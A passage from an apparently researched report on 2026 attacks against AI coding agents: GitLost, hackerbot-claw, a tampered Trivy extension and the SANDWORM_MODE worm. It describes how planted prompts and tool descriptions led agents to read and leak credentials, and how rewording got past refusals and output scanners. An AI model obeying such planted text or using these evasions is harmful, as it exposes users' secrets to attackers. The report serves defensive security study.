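The attempts led Microsoft to examine how Claude Code Action protected its secrets. Claude issues shell commands through a tool called Bash, and the action ran them in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. The action also removed the secrets from the environment variables that those commands received. Anthropic had adopted this protection in response to RyotaK's reports, and it switched on automatically when a workflow accepted users without write access.

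Claude also had a tool for opening files, called Read, which did not go through the sandbox. Bash ran each command as a separate program with the stripped environment variables, but Read ran inside Claude Code's own process, which still had the Anthropic API key in its environment. Linux makes a running process's environment variables available as a file, so Claude could use Read to open the file for its own process and see the key.

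To activate Anthropic's protection, Microsoft tested this in a lab workflow that outsiders could trigger. It planted instructions like those that could arrive in an issue or a comment, and Claude opened the file and printed the key. Models often refuse to reveal credentials, and scanners look for the usual credential formats, but Microsoft's researchers and Guan both found ways around these checks.

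A real attacker would also have needed a way to get the key out, such as a web request, a comment or a public log. Anyone can read a public project's workflow settings, so the attacker could have checked beforehand which of these were available. The harm would have depended on the project. The API key alone lets a thief use Anthropic's models at the owner's expense, but some workflows also hold cloud credentials or publishing tokens.

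Microsoft first had a frontier model probe the running action from the outside for an hour, but the model found nothing useful. The researchers then gave the model the source code of the action and of the software kit beneath it, and directed the search themselves.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic mitigated it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128, which stops Read from opening some sensitive system files. As Microsoft describes it, the fix blocks particular files but leaves Read outside the sandbox. Guan's objection to blocking commands therefore applies here too, because the fix works only if Anthropic has thought of every file that matters. Microsoft sells security products and owns GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Claude Code, but Anthropic's change confirms the finding. Microsoft's main advice was the "Rule of Two", under which a workflow never combines all three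 of untrusted input, access to secrets and a way to act on the outside world.

### The vendors' own projects

Later research found that the vendors themselves were running exposed agents. Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' repositories, which used the default configurations. These attacks were also demonstrations, but they went further than Aikido's test on a private copy. They weaken the claim that only careless maintainers were at risk.

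CyberScoop had quoted Daelman as saying that Gemini's problems were "not an isolated case" because the flaw lies in how most AI models work. Meged put more of the blame on the harness, the ordinary software around the model that manages its tools and permissions. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) gives details that support Meged at least in part. A GitHub issue led Claude Code to run an attacker's code and give up credentials for GitHub and Anthropic. Anthropic released several patches and this time assigned a CVE. In Gemini CLI, Meged got around restrictions on which shell commands the agent could run. Google rated this flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs without a person present, even though this would break some existing set-ups.

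The attack on Codex used an instruction file, AGENTS.md. OpenAI's workflow ran the agent in several stages that shared one folder, and the file in that folder was writable. If an attacker got text into the file during one stage, the agent treated it as guidance in the next. OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Other organisations that run Codex in several passes over a shared folder may still be vulnerable.

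### Private files in a public comment

In the attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot, the researchers mostly sought credentials. An agent can also leak private material without giving the attacker a credential. Levi demonstrated this in *GitLost* in July 2026 on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub had begun previewing in February. Maintainers describe a task in plain English, and GitHub turns the description into a workflow that runs an agent. Levi is research lead at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

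GitHub had planned for prompt injection by preventing the agent from writing to a project directly. The agent proposes an action, such as a comment, and a separate job with its own permissions carries it out. Noma's test workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

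The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a note from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. Its requests included questions about the contents of the README, a project's introductory file, in one public and one private repository. The agent answered both in a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) confirms that Noma used only its own repositories, so no outside organisation lost data. The private file held little more than a title and a short description, but the agent could have posted a more valuable file in the same way.

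The agent could reach the private repository because the researchers had separately supplied a personal access token, a credential that carries its owner's permissions, with a scope that included that repository. mcp.directory's *GitLost* examined the published configuration and found that the workflow's stated permissions allowed it only to read its own repository, and that the only write action allowed was a comment. The agent's GitHub tools could use even the token only to read. Noma's agent was a confused deputy, like the one in Ines's calendar project.

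Several developers therefore objected that GitLost was not a vulnerability in GitHub. GitHub advises users in its documentation to give an agent access to as few repositories as possible, and Noma had done the opposite. Noma did choose the token, but a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and mcp.directory argues that some real organisations probably use one broad token because it is more convenient than many narrow ones. Nobody has published a count of such set-ups.

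The guardrails failed after a small change in wording. Expert Insights reports that the model refused a standalone request for the private file but complied when the researchers phrased it as a continuation of the earlier items. mcp.directory says the same change defeated a separate job that scans the agent's output for threats. Expert Insights also identifies the model as Copilot, whereas the configuration that mcp.directory reproduced specifies Claude Opus 4.6. Levi found the successful wording by trying variations, which any attacker could do. Agents sometimes refuse, as one did in a real attack on the ambient-code project, but an attacker who can open another issue can try again.

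GitHub did not change its code in response to GitLost. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning organisations about sharing keys between repositories, but The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not added it. GitHub had known that Noma was about to publish but did not answer The Register's request for comment. Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* in September that nobody had reported a confirmed case of exploitation.

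GitHub made two other changes to the product that bear on the problem, though it presented neither as a fix for GitLost. On 11 June, before the disclosure, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that maintainers could run these workflows without such a token, which removes one reason to store a broad credential beside an agent. In November GitHub made the product generally available, with read-only access as the default and separate jobs for writing. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that these protections do not cover custom jobs or workflows to which a maintainer gives direct write permission. They would not have prevented GitLost either, because Noma's agent already had read-only access and posted its comment through the separate job. To prevent this leak, an organisation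 has to keep private repositories out of reach of any agent that answers the public.

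## The hackerbot-claw campaign and the altered Trivy extension

On 20 February 2026, three days after the unauthorised Cline release, someone opened a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and listed addresses for cryptocurrency donations. By 2 March the account had attacked at least seven public projects, including projects from Microsoft, the monitoring company Datadog and Aqua Security, which makes the vulnerability scanner Trivy. The attacker stole credentials, and somebody used a stolen token to empty Trivy's repository. Only one of the seven attacks was a prompt injection, and it failed because the targeted agent refused to comply.

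During the same days, someone published two altered versions of Trivy's editor extension. Their payload was prompts for whatever agents the victim had installed. Most accounts attribute these versions to hackerbot-claw, although the first apparently came out before the bot attacked Trivy.

### Old mistakes in build workflows

*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) gives the fullest account of the campaign. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells a tool that blocks unexpected connections from build workflows.

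Against six of the seven projects, the bot exploited mistakes that programmers were making long before they had AI agents, and no language model on the victim's side was involved. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by changes from a fork, but a trigger called pull_request_target overrides this by running the workflow with the target project's own permissions. Some projects used this trigger and then ran code from the stranger's fork. Others inserted a branch name or a file name into a shell command, so the bot put a command in the name. At awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language, the bot made six attempts in 18 hours and finally sent itself a token that could change the project.

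Accounts differ on how many of the attacks worked. Sharma gives three figures on a single page (at least four, five, and at least six of the seven), while Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counts three confirmed out of six, leaving out the last target. Both are sure that the attacks on Trivy, awesome-go and the cloud-software project Akri worked. At Microsoft and Datadog, the evidence is mainly a pause of about two and a half minutes in steps that should take almost no time. At RustPython, the build machine began to run the bot's command but could not decode it. The total reaches six only if all three of these count as breaches. Sharma took the speed of Datadog's emergency fix as a sign that the company had confirmed an attack, but a careful team would patch just as fast after a near miss. Datadog describes an agent "attempting to exploit" such flaws.

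It is also unclear how much the bot did alone. In an advisory circulated through the Open Source Security Foundation, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, Robinson (2026) called the campaign autonomous, as did Sharma. Cohen, whose employer Pillar Security sells protection for AI systems, found signs that a person was also involved. The bot pushed its first changes 11 seconds after copying one project, too fast for a human to have typed them. But someone had started the account's workflow by hand ten times, in four working sessions. Shortly after the bot succeeded at Trivy, the same operator made the public profile update much less often, presumably to attract less notice. Cohen concludes that a human chose the targets and made the decisions, and that a language model wrote and delivered the attacks. This explanation seems better, since the main evidence for full autonomy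 is the attacker's description of itself.

### The instruction file at ambient-code

The prompt injection came early on 28 February, about ninety minutes after the attack on Trivy. It targeted ambient-code/platform, an open-source project that used Claude Code to review proposed changes.

The maintainers' workflow used pull_request_target, fetched the files from the stranger's fork and had permission to write to the project's code. They had also set the same wildcard as Cline, so any GitHub user could start the agent. Claude Code Action logged a security warning about the wildcard, but the run continued. The workflow then instructed Claude to read CLAUDE.md as the project's master instructions. That file also came from the fork, so the stranger controlled its contents.

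In its first proposed change, the bot replaced 109 lines of documentation in CLAUDE.md with requests written in a friendly, casual tone. It asked Claude to report in a hidden comment in the project's README that the injection had worked, to commit and push that edit, and to post a comment approving the proposed change for merging. The bot also made a trivial edit to an installation script, apparently to make the change look like an ordinary contribution. It then tagged Claude in a comment to start a second review.

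Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, recognised the attack within 82 seconds and opened its public review with a warning. It pointed out that if a maintainer merged the change, every later Claude session on the project would load the hostile file.

Twelve minutes later the bot tried again, dropping the chatty tone and presenting its demands as review guidelines, written like a project policy on consistency. Claude loaded the false file along with five genuine guidance files, then read the list of changes. According to the reasoning in the run's summary, it recognized that the CLAUDE.md in its own session was the malicious version from the change under review, and decided to ignore the instructions and "post an honest review instead". Claude told the maintainers not to merge, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. The project later switched off the workflow. In the terms used for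 the other cases, this was a failed attempt in the wild.

A restricted tool list would have limited the damage if Claude had followed the file's instructions. The workflow allowed it to run only four GitHub commands: commenting on a proposed change, viewing it, viewing the differences, and listing issues. Claude could not have edited the README or pushed a commit, but it could have posted the false approval as a comment, and a hurried maintainer might have trusted it.

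A more ambitious attacker could have tried to steal the workflow's Claude credential instead of defacing the README. Anthropic did not fix the flaw that Microsoft found in Claude's file-reading tool until May, though it is unknown whether Claude could have reached the credential in this set-up. Guan and RyotaK both showed that a comment or an issue is enough to make an agent publish a credential it can reach. The tool list therefore protected against this bot's demands but may have been weak protection against theft.

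### Two refusals are a small sample

Sharma wrote that Claude's detection was the only defence in the campaign that held, and Cohen called it the only control that stopped an attack at the point of execution. The comparison is a little unfair to the other projects, where the attacker's commands went straight to a shell without passing through a model that could have refused them. Trivy's workflow, for example, ran the attacker's code without any model checking it.

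The refusals are still useful evidence because researchers mostly measure resistance to injection with their own attacks on systems they control. Here an outsider without permission tried to fool a working agent that anyone could trigger, and the agent caught both attempts before a person had to step in.

But two attempts are very few. If they were independent, a model that obeyed half of all such instructions would still refuse both a quarter of the time, and by the usual 95% standard, two refusals would rule out only an attack success rate above about 78%. In fact they were not independent, since one attacker made both against the same model and workflow, and wrote the second in response to the first.

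Both attempts were also fairly easy to spot. The bot's instructions had nothing to do with reviewing code, and the first version included an instruction to announce the attack's success in the README. Claude's task was to review the hostile text itself, and the list of changes showed genuine documentation being replaced with orders to the reviewer. An agent that loads an instruction file poisoned weeks earlier isn't shown what changed.

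Better-disguised requests had worked in Khan's tests of the Cline workflow and in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. Sonnet 4.6 is newer than the model Khan tested and might have refused his titles too. The ambient-code logs can't be used to check this, because the bot never tried a request as ordinary as installing a helper package. It made only two attempts, and the second was better disguised than the first, using policy language instead of open manipulation.

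### The takeover of Trivy

Trivy checks software for known vulnerabilities, and thousands of organisations run it automatically in their build workflows. Since October 2025, one of Trivy's own workflows had been running on changes from forks with access to a powerful token. The workflow loaded one of its set-up steps from the contributor's copy of the project, although its maintainers had noted in a comment that it never executed a contributor's code. An attacker only had to alter that step to run their own code.

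With the stolen token, the attacker made Trivy's repository private, renamed it and put an empty one in its place. The attacker also deleted every release from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. In *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, Robert describes noticing the problem on 1 March, when an ordinary update on a home system failed. Robert then tested the other ways of installing Trivy and found that nearly all of them depended on the missing releases. Aqua restored the repository that evening, and its maintainers said they had found no changes to the source code.

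These events required no prompt injection, but they matter here because the token also gave the attacker a way to get Aqua's credentials for publishing editor extensions. Cohen believes these included the credential for Microsoft's own marketplace, but the altered versions of the Trivy extension appeared on OpenVSX, the open alternative.

### An extension that gave orders to other agents

In *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, van der Zee and Burckhardt of the security company Socket report that versions 1.8.12 and 1.8.13 of the Trivy extension contained code missing from its public repository. Every version up to 1.8.11 had matched the public code. HEAL Security's *Threat Actors Exploit OpenVSX Aqua Trivy with Malicious AI Prompts*, a summary of their analysis, dates the uploads of the two altered versions to 27 and 28 February.

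The attacker put the new code in the function that runs whenever a programmer opens a project. Before doing its normal work, the extension tried to start five command-line agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Amazon's Kiro CLI. It gave each the same prompt and used the settings that came closest to turning off confirmation requests. The agents ran in the background with their output hidden. If one wasn't installed, the extension moved on to the next without showing an error. Trivy's scanner then worked as usual, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

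The prompt in version 1.8.12 was about 2,000 words long. The attacker told the agent it was a forensic investigator looking into misconduct and instructed it to search the machine for passwords, access tokens, financial records and sensitive messages. The agent was then to report its findings through every channel it could find, including email, chat and ticketing systems. The prompt described this as a legal duty under financial and privacy laws, and failure to report as obstruction. Models are trained not to help with theft, so the attacker evidently hoped that an investigation would look like a legitimate reason to collect the same data.

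The first prompt was poorly suited to theft because the attacker had no reliable way to collect the data. An agent that obeyed might have sent a company's passwords to the company's own legal department. The second prompt, in version 1.8.13, was shorter and more practical. The attacker dropped the investigation and asked for a list of installed tools, MCP servers, login sessions and tokens. The agent was told to save the list in a report and use the login already stored on the machine to upload it to a new repository, posture-report-trivy, in the victim's own GitHub account.

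Socket said that the change "looks like iteration" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). But it also said that the new instructions were vague enough that an agent might make the repository private, which would hide it from the attacker. The attacker does not seem to have tested the whole theft with either version.

Using agents gave security software less to detect, although the extension's own code could have read most of the same files. Conventional malware usually contains the address of a server that receives the stolen data, and security software looks for such addresses. The altered extension contained English text and commands to start well-known programs, and uploads to GitHub from a programmer's computer are common. But relying on agents also made the attack depend on several conditions. The Hacker News notes that the victim needed one of the altered versions and at least one of the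 five agents, that the agent had to accept the permissive settings and reach sensitive data, and that version 1.8.13 also needed a logged-in copy of GitHub's command-line tool.

The attack also required the agent to obey the prompt. Permissive modes stop the program from asking the user for approval, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training about suspicious requests. Cohen's assertion that coding agents in these modes execute the task without judging whether a claim of authority is legitimate is therefore too strong. The same report describes Claude's refusals at ambient-code, which came within a day or so of the extension's release. However, the extension's prompt reached the agents as if the user had typed it, so they had less reason to be suspicious than an agent reading a stranger's file.

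### Two precedents from 2025

An attacker had tried something similar in July 2025 on users of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding agent. The extension had close to a million installs. The attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon shipped that code to users in version 1.84.0. The code contained a prompt with instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon later said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer's systems had changed. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's poor security.

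The compromise of Nx, a widely used build tool for JavaScript projects, did far more damage in August 2025. The attacker stole the project's npm publishing token by exploiting a GitHub workflow that inserted the title of a proposed change into a shell command, then released poisoned versions on 26 August. The installation script in these versions collected credentials itself. It also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on the victim's machine, started them with confirmations off and asked them to list files likely to contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Security companies found more than a thousand of these repositories, but that count doesn't show how much the agents added, because ordinary code did much of the stealing.

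The Trivy and Amazon Q attacks both relied on a prompt inside an editor extension. Like the Nx malware, the Trivy attack used the victim's GitHub account to receive stolen data, but unlike Nx, it had no ordinary code to fall back on if the agents refused. SANDWORM_MODE, malware that also came to light in February 2026, attacks agents by adding a hostile MCP server to their settings.

### No confirmed victims among users

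The public repositories made the Nx attack easy to measure. The same kind of search found nothing for the Trivy extension, and Cohen, Robert, and van der Zee and Burckhardt all report that no public repository called posture-report-trivy has appeared.

Cohen offers two explanations, that nobody installed 1.8.13 while it was available or that the agents sent the data through the other channels that 1.8.12 had named. At least two more are possible, because some agents may have created private repositories, as Socket feared, and others may have refused. A search of public repositories also cannot show what happened to people who had only 1.8.12, because the first prompt never asked for a repository. Robert puts the exposure at about 34 hours and notes that nobody has published installation figures for either version.

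The attack caused harm in the wild because Aqua lost control of its extension, but no theft from any user has been confirmed. The official severity rating of 10 out of 10 describes how bad a successful attack could be, so it is not evidence of theft.

The public records also differ on which versions were dangerous. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry for the vulnerability, dated 5 March, lists only 1.8.12 and says that no other affected artifacts have been identified. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), which followed three weeks later and used information from Google's open-source security team, lists both 1.8.12 and 1.8.13. The later entry is almost certainly right, since Socket had described the code in each version. A company that checks its computers against the CVE entry alone could find 1.8.13 and take it for a safe update.

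### Did the bot publish the extension?

Sources disagree about when version 1.8.12 of the extension was released. HEAL Security and Robert both report 27 February. Cohen puts the theft of Aqua's token, the emptying of the repository and the release within 45 minutes of one another on the morning of 28 February. If the earlier date is right, hackerbot-claw can't have stolen the token on 28 February and then used it to publish the extension, as is usually reported.

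An earlier theft would explain the date. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes a change to Trivy that an account of that name proposed just after midnight UTC on 27 February. The change exploited the same flaw in the same workflow and sent secrets from the build machine's memory to a collection address. BoostSecurity, which sells tools for finding such flaws, recovered the attacker's script and saw that the last data had arrived about nine minutes after the account proposed the change. Robert relays a timeline from Trivy's lead maintainer, compiled from GitHub's audit logs, that shows someone using the stolen token later that day.

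| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 Feb, 00:18 | MegaGame10418 opens a proposed change to Trivy | BoostSecurity |
| 27 Feb, 00:27 | The last data reaches the collection address | BoostSecurity |
| 27 Feb, 12:01 | Someone begins using the stolen token | Robert |
| 27 Feb | Extension version 1.8.12 appears | HEAL Security |
| 28 Feb, 03:28 | hackerbot-claw's code runs in Trivy's workflow | Sharma |
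| 28 Feb, 03:47 | A commit under the bot's name defaces the README | Sharma |
| 28 Feb | Extension version 1.8.13 appears | HEAL Security |
| 1 Mar, 00:14 | A script begins deleting Trivy's releases | Robert |

HEAL Security adds that OpenVSX no longer carried either version by the end of 28 February. If that is correct and the exposure lasted about 34 hours, version 1.8.12 was online by roughly 2 p.m. UTC on the 27th, within two hours of the first use of the stolen token and more than thirteen hours before the bot's code ran at Trivy. The first altered version therefore very probably came from the earlier theft, though the second could have come from either theft.

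The two accounts may still belong to one person. Trivy's lead maintainer considered them "likely the same attacker" based on the country, the requesting software and a fingerprint of the token. The bot's campaign against other projects also began about five hours after the first theft. But the accounts behaved very differently. MegaGame10418 took the secrets quietly and closed its proposed change within about a minute, while hackerbot-claw boasted in Trivy's README that it had found a leaked token and revoked it to keep the project safe. That claim was false or at least incomplete, since someone still had enough access to delete the releases almost a day later.

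BoostSecurity also found MegaGame10418 attacking a New Relic test repository on 27 January. The account suspected in the Cline case, glthub-actions, probed a New Relic test repository on the same day. The overlap is weak evidence of a connection, because several other accounts were trying the same thing there.

Outsiders now have difficulty checking the maintainer's judgement. GitHub removed both accounts used in the attacks, and according to StepSecurity's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*, the discussion in which the maintainers disclosed the incident disappeared in March. The extension clearly belongs to the wider attack on Trivy. Hackerbot-claw's operator plausibly wrote the extension's prompts, but that depends on the maintainers having matched the two accounts correctly.

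### The credentials that still worked

Aqua began replacing its credentials on 1 March but missed some, as Cline had the month before. On 19 March an attacker used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub component to hostile code, so projects began running it without having changed anything. More malicious releases followed three days later. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) treats these events and the February theft as stages of a single attack. The name of a criminal group, TeamPCP, appears in the code of the March malware, though it might have been put there to mislead investigators. No published evidence shows that the group ran hackerbot-claw.

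The March attacker stole the data with ordinary code rather than prompts. The code took secrets from the memory of build machines and searched more than 50 known file locations, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose address imitated Aqua's. It did not rely on a model that could refuse, so it worked whether or not the victim had an AI agent.

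## SANDWORM_MODE: malware that adds a hostile MCP server to several assistants

On 20 February 2026, a week before the altered Trivy extension appeared, the security company Socket disclosed a worm (malware that copies itself from one victim to the next) on npm. Socket's *SANDWORM_MODE* named the worm after switches in its code and counted at least 19 malicious packages from two publisher accounts. Most had names similar to those of popular packages, to catch programmers who mistyped. Three imitated Claude Code, and one imitated OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker had installed on users' machines three days earlier.

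The worm did most of its stealing with ordinary code. It also installed an MCP server on the victim's machine, registered it with up to five coding assistants, and used its tool descriptions to tell the assistants' models to collect credentials. This was prompt as payload, since the attacker's code was already running. It was a real attack on the public, although no published analysis names a victim. The attacker may never have received anything from the part that relied on agents.

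### From a misspelt package to a hostile server

One of the packages, suport-color, imitated supports-color, which detects whether a program can display colours. The copy worked correctly, but it also ran hidden code as soon as a program loaded it. The code searched for npm and GitHub tokens, other secrets in environment variables, and cryptocurrency keys, and sent off the cryptocurrency keys at once. On a programmer's own computer, it waited 48 to 96 hours before unpacking its second stage, because automated scanners usually watch a package for only a few minutes. On a build machine, which may exist only briefly, it unpacked the second stage immediately.

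The second stage spread the worm with stolen credentials, sent out the remaining data and ran a module called McpInject. This module created a hidden folder in the user's home folder and wrote an MCP server into it. According to SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack*, the module built the server and folder names at random from lists of words that programmers use, so a search for any one name would miss most copies.

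The server offered three tools, for indexing a project, checking its code and scanning its dependencies. Each tool's description included instructions for the model to first read the user's SSH keys (which give access to other computers), Amazon cloud credentials, npm tokens and the files where projects keep passwords. The model was then supposed to pass the contents to the tool in an argument called "context" without mentioning it.

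In *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for Endor Labs, Raj (2026) explains why a model might comply. The attacker presented reading credentials as a technical requirement for the tool to work properly and gave exact file locations, which models follow more readily than vague requests. The three tools also did tasks that a programmer might well ask an agent to do, so the model had an ordinary reason to call them.

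### One module for five products

McpInject looked for the settings files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. Continue is an extension for Visual Studio Code, and Windsurf is a code editor with its own agent. In each file it found, the module added an entry under "mcpServers", next to any servers the user had already set up. The entry contained the command for starting the hostile server and had the same format as a genuine entry.

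The attacker could use one module for all five assistants because they share a standard. The same server could work with any of them, their settings files used the same heading, and any of the models could read a tool description in English. Only the locations of the settings files differed. The attacker also didn't need a vulnerability in the assistants, because programs running as the user can normally change the user's settings.

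Claude Code may never have loaded the server if Socket's list of files is complete. For Claude Code, Socket lists only settings.json, but eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* identifies .claude.json as the file used for MCP connections. Raj lists both files.

Models also differ in how readily they follow such descriptions. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested their own hostile tool descriptions on seven products, including all the worm's targets except Windsurf. Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, while Cursor was highly susceptible, including to attacks that hid data in a tool's arguments. The worm used its "context" argument in much the same way. However, Raj, SafeDep and Socket report no test of whether any of the five products would follow the worm's own text.

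### Why ask an agent?

Like the altered Trivy extension, the worm could have read the files itself, so it is odd that it prompted a model to read them.

The need for access is a weak explanation for why the worm used the agents to collect secrets. Raj suggests that it left SSH keys and cloud credentials mainly to the agents, but also lists both among the data that the worm's sending module packaged. The hostile server could have read them too, since it was a normal program with the user's permissions. In another attack, someone published an infected copy of a genuine MCP server. The security company Koi points out that such a server runs as part of the coding tool and often receives credentials to do its job, so it hardly needs to look for them.

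An agent can be better than a fixed search at finding secrets in unexpected places, and the Nx malware used agents for this. SANDWORM_MODE's prompt instead listed file locations and keywords, so it made little use of the agent's judgement.

Persistence is a better reason for adding the server than for including the prompt. Someone who notices the typing mistake may delete the package the next day, but the entry in the settings remains. The assistant would then start the server in each new session, perhaps for months, and the server could read credentials the user created in that time without using a model. The worm also changed the template that Git, the program that records changes to code, uses for new projects, which gave it another way to stay on the machine. Every project the user later created or copied would then contain scripts that used ordinary code to steal npm tokens when the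 user saved or uploaded changes.

The best reason for an attacker to involve the model is concealment. An agent opening a credentials file looks to security software like a trusted program doing roughly what it always does. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (July 2026) calls the method "living off the AI toolchain", after the older practice of attacking a computer with its built-in programs.

CrowdStrike studied 14 of the worm's behaviours. Only nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers. Detection worked best when a process running JavaScript touched a file or command that has few legitimate uses. It failed when the worm released packages or committed code, because busy projects do the same thousands of times a day. The delay of two to four days also made detection harder, because a company may no longer have the record of the installation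 when the worm changes the settings.

These numbers come from one company, which sells detection software and has little reason to understate what its product can catch. They cover the whole worm, so they don't show how much the attacker gained by using agents.

Using an agent to conceal an attack also creates risks for the attacker, because the model may refuse the request or mention it to the user despite the instruction not to. SANDWORM_MODE relied on the user to start the assistant with the user's own settings, whereas the Trivy extension and the Nx malware started agents themselves with confirmations turned off. A cautious programmer might therefore have seen a request to approve reading an SSH key. The worm's first stage had also already searched the machine by conventional means, which gave security software an earlier chance to notice it.

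The attacker may also just have been experimenting, and added the MCP server without a clear plan for using it. Socket judged the worm to be a pre-release build. Its routine for wiping the user's home folder was switched off, and it had settings for using a local language model to rewrite its own code but no working code to do this. SafeDep found that one package, yarsg, lacked the malware it was supposed to load, probably because the attacker forgot to include it.

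### What happened to the collected secrets

Raj found that the hostile server only saved the data it received from a model to a file on the same machine. The server had no code for sending the file anywhere, and Raj found no code in either stage of the worm that collected it later. The attacker might not have finished the code for retrieving the file, or might have meant to fetch it with other malware or a later version.

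Descriptions of the worm are often unclear on this point. Socket wrote that the server stored the secrets for later exfiltration, which is a reasonable guess about the attacker's purpose. CrowdStrike wrote that the server instructed assistants to read and exfiltrate credentials. Raj's conclusion refers to confirmed "active exploitation", which is fair for the campaign, since someone published working malware to a public registry. But none of the three shows that the attacker received a credential collected by an agent. CrowdStrike's published example of a detection comes from an emulation of the worm. CrowdStrike also describes the wiping routine as if it were active, although Socket, Raj and SafeDep all found it disabled.

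The worm's ordinary code was more dangerous. It could send cryptocurrency keys to the attacker within seconds of a program loading the package, and it had three separate ways to send out other data. Endor Labs, which sells malware detection, says it flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication. npm later removed them, and Cloudflare shut down the addresses that received the data. People may have lost secrets before then, but there is no public count of victims.

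### Start-up hooks in Miasma and ChainDrop

Later worms used agents' settings in a simpler way. Many coding agents and editors let a project specify a command that runs when someone opens the folder or begins a session. Teams use these start-up hooks to set up a programmer's tools, but an attacker who can change the settings can make a hook run a malicious command. The program around the model runs the command, so the attacker does not have to manipulate the model, and the attack is not prompt injection.

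SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes how the Miasma worm added six files to the open-source project mantine-datatable in June 2026, in a change disguised as a routine update by GitHub's automation. Five of the files served only to start the sixth, which loaded a program for stealing credentials. At 4.3 megabytes, this loader was too large for GitHub's code search to index. Across the campaign, SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories and launchers for seven tools: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and three package managers. Most tools that run commands on opening a folder first require the user to trust it, but only once, and SafeDep notes that developers often accept the prompt without reading it.

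The other launchers worked regardless of how the model responded, but the one for Cursor seems to have been an exception. The worm put it among Cursor's rules, which are instructions for the model, so it probably depended on the model following them.

Miasma also reached beyond individual projects. Tenable, another security company, reports that worms of this family searched the user's home folder for the settings of known agents and added hooks there. Those settings can include the same Claude Code file that SANDWORM_MODE changed. A hook in the home folder can run in every project the victim opens, whereas a hook in a shared project reaches colleagues who download the project. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a successor that used a stolen GitHub token to add such files to every project the victim could change. The successor reached 73 Microsoft repositories that month.

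The ChainDrop worm followed on August 4, when someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a widely used JavaScript package, and released infected versions of it and related packages, according to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026). Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted more than 400 infected packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that Aikido counted more than 1,300.

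Unlike SANDWORM_MODE, ChainDrop has well-documented effects on real users. Unit 42 detected it running in ten environments and found 453 public repositories that matched its method of uploading stolen data. Those repositories belonged to only five accounts, so the repository count is a poor measure of how many people lost data.

The worm added a hook for Claude Code and a similar task for Visual Studio Code. Each ran a loader stored in the other tool's folder, which made the files look as if they belonged there. In the build that Unit 42 analyzed, the Claude Code hook was broken. Its loader looked for the main program in the Visual Studio Code folder, but the worm had put that program only in the Claude Code folder. So opening the project in Visual Studio Code could start the theft, but starting a Claude Code session could not. *ChainDrop* (Fogel, 2026) treats both routes as working, but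 is based on studying the files without running them. Other builds may not have had the mistake.

A working hook is more reliable for an attacker than a prompt. Fogel points out that a hook can run before the user types anything, so a filter on the model's input has nothing to examine. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes code that runs after the user trusts a project but before the first request. In a laboratory demonstration reported in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues added hostile hooks to updates of harmless plugins. They compromised all seven agent programs they tested, with a success rate of up to 92.5% on a single program.

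Yassin and Rapoport (2026), in *Shai-Hulud’s New Frontier*, link the use of hooks to a change on 8 July, when npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default. That gave attackers a good reason to look for other ways to run code, but it can't have been the source of the idea, because Miasma was already using hooks in June. OpenSourceMalware traces the folder-opening method to an even earlier campaign, PolinRider, which researchers found in more than 1,900 public repositories. Attackers also kept using installation scripts. ChainDrop carried one in August, and Daws (2026), in *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK*, reported in October that the worm had returned in another npm package, again with an installation script.

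## Instructions hidden in the data that connected services return

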